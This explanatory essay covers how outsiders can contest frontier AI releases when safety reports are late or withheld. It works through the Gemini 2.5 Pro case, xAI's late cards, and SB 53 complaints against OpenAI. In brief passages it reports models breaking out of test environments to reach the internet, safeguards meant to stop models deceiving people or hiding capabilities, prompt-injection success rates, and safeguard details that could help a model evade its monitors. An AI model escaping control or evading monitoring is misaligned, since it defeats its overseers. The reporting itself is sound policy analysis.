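# Challenging an AI model release from outside when the safety documents are late or withheld

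## What can be challenged, and what an outsider needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, limits the term to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company, whether to a few partners, selected customers or everyone. Governments have begun to play a role in some releases, but the company that built a model usually decides whether it is safe enough, and also writes the documents that anyone else would use to judge that decision.

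Safety documents sometimes come out after the model, sometimes with passages missing, and sometimes not at all. An outsider is anyone other than the developer and any authority that rules on the release, such as a campaign group, a researcher, a customer, a competitor or a member of the public. An outsider who thinks a release was reckless, or that the developer broke its own rules, has the first difficulty of finding a decision to object to.

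### The release decision

Risk managers separate measuring a risk from accepting it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places deployment decisions in risk evaluation, the step where an organisation compares the risk it has measured with criteria it set earlier, then either accepts the risk or works to reduce it. Deciding to release a model means accepting its risk for a particular audience.

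Developers usually widen access to a model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: research, where the model runs only in isolated computing environments; internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. External deployment can start with a preview for a few partners, then expand to selected customers and finally to general release, and a developer may stop at any point. Anthropic stopped partway with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. After a 24-hour review for signs that the model might damage internal systems, the company opened an early version to its staff on 24 February. Tests then showed a large jump in the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for defensive work.

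A developer can also release one model in two forms at once. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A release may therefore involve several decisions with different dates, and any deadline that runs from release has to specify which date it means.

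Outsiders see least of a model's use inside the company that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that developers already use their strongest models to do AI research, generate training data and evaluate other models, with little external oversight. Definitions of internal deployment differ: most writers include a model only while the developer alone has access to it, but Charnock and colleagues also include models that do such sensitive work inside the company while customers use them too. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that exclusive access can be permanent, in which case there is never a release to challenge.

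At Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, the people who decide whether a release goes ahead all belong to the company's own governance. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already impose much of the risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Constantin reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that this framework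 was under revision, so these details may change. At Amazon, senior leaders make what the company calls a "go/no-go decision". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon 10% on whether it has designated people who can advise and challenge management about risk.

### Three documents

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which risks it tests for and which safeguards each level of risk requires. For example, one capability threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic commits to using filters that block dangerous exchanges, controlling who is exempt from the filters, and protecting the model from theft. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counts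 nine developers whose policies contain capability thresholds of some kind.

A framework has weaknesses as a standard for judging a complaint. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. It is much harder to prove that a company crossed a threshold worded as "significantly help" than one stated as a number. Frameworks also change. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a complainant has to establish which one applied on the day in question. Breaking a voluntary promise is also not in itself illegal, and Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, with legal definitions handled in separate compliance documents. Likewise, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework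 in May to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European requirements.

A risk assessment goes further and explains how dangerous the developer thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. Anthropic's version, the Risk Report, covers all its publicly available models and some internal ones. It explains how the company thinks they could cause catastrophe, the test evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* singles out this reasoning as missing from system cards. It is what a challenger would most want to read, but it does not come with each release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In between, a newly released model gets its own risk analysis if the company judges it significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

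A system card, or model card, describes one model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judges that the model could help a person with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", and explains who may use which version.

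### Late, withheld, redacted, incomplete

A safety document is late if it appears after the model's release, or after a date set by law or by a promise. Outsiders can eventually read it, but until then people are using a model that no outsider can assess. By the time a complaint reaches anyone with the power to act, the document may have been published, making the complaint moot.

From outside, a safety document the developer has withheld looks the same as one nobody wrote. A challenger may need a legal power to demand documents just to find out whether it exists.

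Anthropic commits to disclosing each redaction in its public Risk Reports and to trying to give a brief reason for it. It calls a report "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with the conclusions. An external reviewer must then read a fuller version and comment publicly, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. But this requirement applies only when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and in September 2026 Anthropic still judged its newest model well below its human researchers. The officers, the board or the trust decide whether a report is significantly redacted. The trust can also ask for an external review at any time.

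A system card can come out on release day with nothing blacked out and still leave outsiders unable to check important claims. This problem is harder to spot because nothing marks what is missing. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. These depend on in-house testing software, proprietary methods, very large amounts of computing or settings that the public service does not offer. The card also reported, under a reassuring headline, that some safety measures had got worse since earlier models. Simula found comparable limits in cards from OpenAI and Google, and rated Anthropic's better on some points. Its researchers compared documents and did not test the models, so the finding concerns what readers can verify, and the results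 may well be right.

### Why developers hold material back

The most common reason for withholding information is trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosing how a developer divides its computing power, or which models descend from which, could reveal research plans to competitors. They also worry that news of one company shifting heavily towards internal use might push others to speed up.

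Security is another reason to withhold details. A detailed account of the safeguards is useful to people who want to get round them, and possibly to a model that is trying to evade its monitors. Documents may also be late because tests are unfinished. The most demanding evaluations, in which a model works through long tasks by itself, take a lot of computing and are hard to run reliably, and early figures can mislead. Anthropic disclosed in its card for Claude Mythos Preview that, late in the evaluation, it had found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. Embarrassment is also a factor, and Charnock and colleagues concede that no form of disclosure removes it entirely.

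However, without the documents nobody else can check the decision, and the company making it has a financial interest in the answer. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes opacity caused by the complexity of machine learning from opacity caused by deliberate withholding. Disclosure rules will do little about complexity, but a company or a legislature can reverse a decision to withhold.

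Trade secrets and security are good reasons to edit a safety document but poor reasons to withhold it entirely, because the remedies that Charnock and colleagues propose (summaries, short delays, and fuller versions for regulators and for trusted third parties under a duty of confidence) address most of the concern. The argument from unfinished tests is weaker still, since tests too immature to publish are a reason to hold back the model along with the card. Outside access also uncovers problems. Charnock and colleagues cite a researcher from the evaluation group METR who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found vulnerabilities that were new to the company.

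OpenAI now lets four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work on its premises, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they may see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and that public reports will follow. OpenAI chose the four and agreed the terms with them. A campaign group has no claim to the same access, though it could cite what they publish.

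### Five questions

Abiri argues that people accept power more readily when they can get a "credible second look". This requires an accessible channel, an impartial reviewer, effective redress, published timelines, and access to the material for reviewers. He writes about AI systems that rank, filter and decide about people, but the same requirements also hold for a model release. An outsider can apply them to a particular case by asking five questions.

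1. Is there a decision that can be contested? Courts and agencies generally review an act with an author and a date, such as a licence, an approval or a refusal. A blog post announcing a model may be none of these.

2. Who may contest it? Standing is the legal entitlement to bring a particular challenge. Courts often look for an injury to the challenger in particular, which fits badly with a risk spread over everyone. Some laws leave the matter to a public enforcer, an official such as a state attorney general who alone may bring a case. In licensing there is also intervention, where an outsider becomes a party to the proceeding with a party's rights.

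3. By when, counted from what event? The filing window is the period in which a challenge must be lodged, and the event that starts it matters as much as the length. If the clock starts at release and the system card comes a month later, the challenger has lost a month before having any grounds. If it starts at publication, a document that never appears never starts it.

4. With what access to restricted material? The record is the set of documents on which a decision rests and against which a reviewer judges it. A protective order lets named people read confidential documents under a duty of secrecy. It can rescue a challenge, at a price, because a campaigner who has read the key test result under such an order cannot tell the public about it.

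5. What can the challenger obtain? It may be an answer, documents, a fine, a delay or a withdrawal. They differ a good deal in value: after a fine, the model can stay on sale.

There is some evidence on the second and fifth questions. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traced 43 disputes in which people made explicit demands of those who build, use or govern AI systems. Public-interest groups tended to step in where harm was diffuse and hard to attribute to one victim, which is where a strict rule on standing would shut them out. Institutions' responses included avoiding scrutiny, delaying and making strategic concessions, and challengers' success was often partial or reversible. The disputes were chosen because they were prominent and well documented, so the sample cannot show how often challenges succeed, and it probably leaves out those that ended without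 attention. Many of the disputes concern a system's decision about a particular person, and most are not about releases.

### What a licence adds

Several early proposals for regulating frontier AI would have required developers to hold a licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discussed requiring one for wide deployment and perhaps another for development, since someone could steal a model before its release, but it reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities. *Certified Safe* (2024), which set out a detailed approval scheme, cited Senate testimony in favour of licensing from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. These proposals were concerned with safety, but a licence would also help outsiders challenge a release.

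Under a licensing system, the developer has to apply, so an identifiable body has to make a decision before the release and be able to defend it. Public notice tells outsiders that the application exists and can start a filing window. The papers the developer files become a record. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), US administrative law would normally require an AI licensing agency to publish its criteria for comment, support them with evidence and apply them consistently.

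A company that clears its own model for release is both applicant and judge. It doesn't have to announce that a decision is pending. It may later publish a system card, but it chooses what to include, and a reader who finds the reasoning inadequate has no reviewer to appeal to unless a law provides one.

Licensing also has limits. The public has a right to comment on the agency's general rules, but not automatically on each application. The agency must have a reasonable basis for failing a model, but that duty mainly protects the developer, and an outsider who wants to challenge an approval still needs standing. The agency's file would contain the same trade secrets as the company's, so the parties would have to argue over redactions and protective orders again.

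## Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, and for three weeks published nothing about how it had tested the model for danger. California's SB 53 and the EU's reporting deadline had not yet taken effect, so critics could judge Google only against its own promises. They relied mainly on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including Google and xAI, made at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

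### From release to open letter

Google launched the model on 25 March as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, saying that it beat rivals on industry benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days all of Google's free users, hundreds of millions of people, could use it. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, pointed out that the announcement did not contain the word "safety". It said this mattered because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Google's model was supposedly better than theirs. Without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the same warning applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

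On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that builds the Gemini models, told Fortune magazine that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the website TechCrunch that there was no report because this was an "experimental" release. Fortune also asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, or its American counterpart had examined the model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published on 9 April, reported that Google did not say, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

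Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, alongside a version that it now called a "preview". The card was six pages long, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager" and noted that it lacked results from attempts to trick the model into, for example, giving instructions for bioweapons. He suggested that Google either had not finished its testing or had a new policy of withholding the results until every user had the model.

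Google replaced the card on 28 April with a 17-page version that reported specific tests. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, but not yet to a dangerous level. The new version also mentioned "third-party external testers" for the first time, without naming them. Google published a longer report in late June.

By then PauseAI, a group that wants a moratorium on frontier AI development, had taken up the case. It called a protest outside DeepMind's London headquarters for 30 June and asked its volunteers to email their members of parliament. On 29 August it published PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to DeepMind's chief executive and signed by 60 parliamentarians from Westminster and the devolved legislatures. Three more people have since signed. The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments.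 A Google spokesperson replied in the press that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments".

### The charge, paragraph by paragraph

AGORA's archived copy of the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Three are relevant to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of those three contains a date or a number of days. The text also does not define "deploy".

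Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their models "before deploying" them, and should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had done the testing in time, and nobody has produced evidence that it had not. The late card raises the suspicion Bankston voiced, but a company can finish its tests and still be slow to write them up. PauseAI's briefing, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, claims only that Google broke the "spirit" of this paragraph, and that seems about right on the public evidence.

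In August Google told TIME that the British institute had tested Gemini 2.5, but had received the model only after its release on 25 March. The institute's findings therefore could not have influenced the decision to release. It is harder to say whether this broke paragraph I. The paragraph lists independent evaluators, a company's "home government", which it defines as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, and other bodies that government thinks appropriate. Google's home government is the United States, even though DeepMind is in London. Google could also argue that outside testing before release was not "appropriate", since the company itself judges what is appropriate.

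In Paragraph VII, companies promise to "provide public transparency" on how they carry out the earlier paragraphs, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. The promise has no deadline and Google did eventually publish, so it is hard to show that the delay broke it. Still, a report on a model's dangers is most useful when people start using the model, and most readers of the promise would have expected it then. Google might have defended the delay by citing the exception for secrets, but its statements to Fortune and TIME did not mention that exception.

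The accusation is strongest under paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing risk. A company that used no outside testers could easily keep this promise by saying so. In April Google did not answer a direct question about government testers. Its first card did not mention outside testing, and the amended one did not name any testers. Google named some only in August, after the letter, when it told TIME that they included the British institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

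Google has one reasonable defence. Paragraph VIII refers to a company's models in general and does not clearly require a list of testers for each one. In a report to the OECD, Google said it might bring in outside evaluators when it needs relevant expertise to judge how close a model is to one of its danger thresholds. This general account arguably satisfies the wording, but it does not show whether anyone outside Google had examined the model that hundreds of millions of people could use, which is what the reporters were asking.

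The letter left out a firmer commitment that the critics could have cited. At the White House in July 2023, Google had promised to publish reports, including safety evaluations, "for all new significant model public releases" more powerful than the industry's best at the time. Google's own benchmark claims put Gemini 2.5 Pro in that class. The White House promise also lacks a deadline, but it applies to public releases, and it is hard to argue that a free product open to everyone was not one. PauseAI chose the Seoul text partly to protect the standing of the international summits, which Britain had started.

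### "Experimental" and "preview"

A promise to publish needs a triggering event. If that event is "deployment" and the company decides what counts as deployment, it can delay publication by calling the release something else.

Doshi said that Google releases an experimental version in a limited way, improves the model using feedback from users, and publishes a card describing the tests it has already run when the production version is ready. In practice, Google published nothing with the experimental version and a short card with the preview. It promised a fuller report, "once per model family", for the final version. According to PauseAI, the experimental and preview versions were essentially the same model.

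The danger from a model depends on what it can do and who can use it, and labeling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" changed neither. Doshi also said that Google had already run the safety tests, in which case it could have published a summary with little extra work. There is a case for publishing in stages, because a report on a model that is still changing will soon be out of date, and a rushed card may contain mistakes. That argument would have been fairly good if Google had given the experimental version to only a few hundred volunteers.

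Google had commercial reasons to ship early. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on Tuesday, 25 March. In *Google I/O 2025*, Pichai (2025) told the company's annual developer conference that Google used to save its best models for that event, but was now just as likely to release its most intelligent model "on a Tuesday in March".

Another drawback of the "once per model family" rule, as Bankston pointed out, is that it might leave out versions Google later adapts for special purposes, such as coding or cybersecurity. These versions can behave quite differently from the original model.

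In the same period, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, labeling it "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. Yet OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose published evaluation had found some risks below the company's limit for release. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that limit.

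The parliamentarians asked Google to adopt a simpler definition, under which a model is deployed once the public can use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have counted as deployed on its first day. The definition would still exclude previews restricted to selected partners and models used only inside a company, so a developer could give many people access to powerful models before publishing anything.

### Other late cards

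Google's delay was not unusual. In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and published its safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously, and gave some information about the tests when Transformer asked. By August, according to TIME, OpenAI had published same-day reports for GPT-5 and other recent launches.

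xAI waited longer. Elon Musk and his team presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world* (2025) reported the next day, without publishing a card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether one existed and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless".

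xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had still not released a safety report, so either the card went online after its stated date or TIME missed it. xAI's main concern in the card was biology. On a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, human experts scored about 22%, and Grok 4 scored 60% or 71% depending on the version. The company had fitted filters against bioweapons requests and considered the overall risk low. A biosecurity researcher who might have wanted to dispute that conclusion in July could not, because xAI had not yet published it.

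xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, was still publishing some cards late that year. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) carries the date 7 April, and the company noted in it that the model was already available to the public in its apps. One news site, in *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*, put the start of the beta at 17 February. If that is correct, the public had the model for seven weeks before the card appeared, this time under the label "beta".

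At least one result in the Grok 4.20 card deserved an explanation. In a standard test of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model while it uses tools, attacks succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% in the Grok 4 card. The two tests may have used different settings, since xAI had measured Grok 4 with a protective warning in place. But xAI did not present the two figures together, and it judged that the new model posed no significantly greater risk than earlier ones.

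Grok 4.5 followed on 9 July 2026, again with no model card at launch, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which EU law requires, is dated 8 July, six days before the European release. It describes training data and contains no safety tests, but its date suggests that the company can meet a deadline when there is one. SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself, later published a model card and described the card's main purpose as setting out the model's capabilities.

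xAI's model card for its next model, the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), is dated 12 August. Five days later the company corrected its results on four tests, including one on self-harm and one on whether the model lies under pressure. The correction could support publishing early and correcting in public, because readers had most of the card five days sooner and could see from the list of changes which results to distrust. Google and xAI could equally cite it as a reason to wait until the figures are firm.

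### What the critics obtained

The campaign against Google used questions from reporters, a street protest, emails from constituents and a letter. These methods cost little and required no legal standing. They also had no filing deadline, so the parliamentarians could write five months after the release. But Google did not have to answer, and no official was responsible for deciding who was right. Peter Kyle, later the UK's technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation.

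It is hard to tell how much of what Google published was due to the pressure. Google had called its report "forthcoming" a week before Fortune's article, so it may well have published the April card anyway. The criticism more likely led Google to add the reference to outside testers, which it did twelve days after critics began to complain about the card. The clearest gain was the August disclosure to TIME, which named the testers and revealed that the British institute had received the model late. The disclosure was useful to anyone arguing for a law, but it came too late to affect the release, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed available throughout.

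Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind was nearby, in London. When the letter came out, TIME was reporting that xAI had published no safety report at all for Grok 4. But British members of parliament have less influence over a company in California, and xAI had not answered reporters' questions either.

The parliamentarians had asked for a clear definition of deployment, a timetable for future safety reports and, for each new model, the names of the outside testers and the dates of their work. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that the company stood by its testing and reporting and said Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had undergone rigorous checks. Google did not offer a definition or a timetable.

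## California's SB 53 and the complaints against OpenAI

A month after the British parliamentarians asked Google for a definition of deployment and a timetable for its safety reports, California put a definition and a deadline into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The act also requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which had been voluntary. Within six weeks of the act taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it.

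### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has started training one and intends to use more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

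Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller company's report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

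SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

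SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. Under this definition, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed its report on 25 March 2025, whatever Google called the release. A preview for selected partners who use the model in their own work probably counts as deployment, but use by only the developer's staff does not.

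A company can therefore no longer avoid publishing a report by calling a model "experimental," but it might be able to by claiming that a new version is not "substantially modified." SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. If a company called its next version a minor update, an outsider would have to dispute the size of the change without the test results that would show it.

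Someone also has to enforce a legal deadline. If the reported launch dates are right, xAI was late with its system cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 when SB 53 was already in effect. That does not prove a breach, since the law does not require a system card and xAI may have published the required items on another page. An official with the power to question xAI could settle this quickly.

A large developer must also write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards attached to them, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company, but the law does not prescribe what the developer must decide on each. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune. A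 developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material modification. Read literally, this lets a company drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later.

### Redactions, misleading statements and penalties

A developer may redact passages when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the full text for five years. Redactions need no prior approval, and the public has no procedure for contesting them. The retained copy is useful mainly to investigators with the legal power to demand it.

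These rules apply only to passages that a developer removes from a document. Because a transparency report needs to contain just "summaries", a developer can leave out an awkward result from the start and have no redaction to justify.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption does not cover a developer's failure to follow its framework, although good faith might reduce the penalty.

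That penalty can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies to a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the act but face no penalty under it for breaching them. The act does not define what counts as a single violation, and it has no provision for delaying a release or withdrawing a model.

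Only the attorney general may sue for the penalty. An outsider who thinks a report is late or incomplete can write to the attorney general's office, which has no duty to reply. The one formal channel open to the public is for reporting "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of these incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a missing system card does not count as one. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

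Much of the most useful material never reaches outsiders. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. SB 53 exempts these summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. If an employee who works on serious safety risks tells the attorney general about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public, the developer may not punish them for it, and a court can award legal fees to an employee who wins a retaliation suit. For a campaign group, a worried employee inside the company may be the most promising way to get the attorney general's attention.

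### The first complaint: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning OpenAI thought it could help cause significant harm, especially if automated or used at scale. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. On 10 February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that, according to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

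OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

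OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, because the safeguards address models that act against their developer, and a model that can't stay on task for long is less able to do that. But the published requirement, as Nolan describes it, applies to models with high cybersecurity risk and has no condition about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

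The condition is also hard to check. In the April 2025 version of the framework, long-range autonomy is a research category, meaning a risk that OpenAI studies but has set no threshold for. The company has said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's reading makes a safeguard that seemed automatic after a "High" rating depend on the company's own judgement of an ability it cannot yet measure well.

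SB 53 offers a way to test the ambiguity defence. If the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing to amend. If the report added a condition, that was arguably a material modification, which would have required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The defence would also work better against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of failing to comply with the framework, because a company that sincerely misread its own text may still have failed to follow it.

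Based on the reported wording, the Midas Project has the better argument, though any breach looks modest. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.3-Codex caused harm because the safeguards were missing. Johnston called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, change it when necessary, and not break it or lie about it.

Only the attorney general could have brought the case. A representative of the office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency, but could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. This policy is reasonable because publicity can harm a company that turns out to be innocent, but it also means complainants can't tell whether their complaint is being investigated.

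### The second complaint: missing risk tiers

The second complaint concerns the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as the policy document that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI assigns the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own safeguards.

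The Midas Project alleged in its second analysis, which Fortune reported on 14 September, that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year. OpenAI assigned no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and Forlini found that the cards did not mention the tiers or have sections matching the four categories. OpenAI instead evaluated the models under the older Preparedness Framework and rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level.

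OpenAI is unlikely to have been trying to conceal bad news, since it published that rating. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the cards did not rate a danger that had just occurred. In July OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had broken out of their environment and reached the internet.

OpenAI repeated that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to serious risks and the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

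OpenAI's reply does not make clear which of the two documents is binding under SB 53. If it is the May framework, as Fortune assumed, the reply does not answer the complaint. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers it promised, it did not follow the framework. If it assigned them but left them out of its cards, its transparency reports may lack the summaries of framework assessments that SB 53 requires. If the Preparedness Framework is the binding document, OpenAI has a stronger defense on the tiers, but it then has to explain where it sets out its approach to models that escape control, which is part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

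OpenAI could argue more narrowly that a missing tier for harmful manipulation is a matter for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, not Californian law. The code singles out the same four categories that OpenAI uses, while California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. This argument does not work for loss of control, which appears in both the code and the Californian definition. OpenAI might also say that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them, which is plausible for the label itself but less so for the result behind it.

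If a court agreed with the Midas Project, the maximum penalty would depend on how it counted violations. Counting each of the three deficient cards as one violation would give $3 million, while counting the four missing tiers in each card separately would give $12 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* puts AI-related venture capital in California in 2026 at $366 billion, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither penalty would influence a release decision on its own, though an official finding that OpenAI had broken a safety law might.

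The California attorney general's office has announced no action on either complaint. Its next public steps against OpenAI concerned the events of July. When it announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. The announcement came about two weeks after the Midas Project's second analysis, but the timing doesn't prove that the two are connected.

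### The Hugging Face attack

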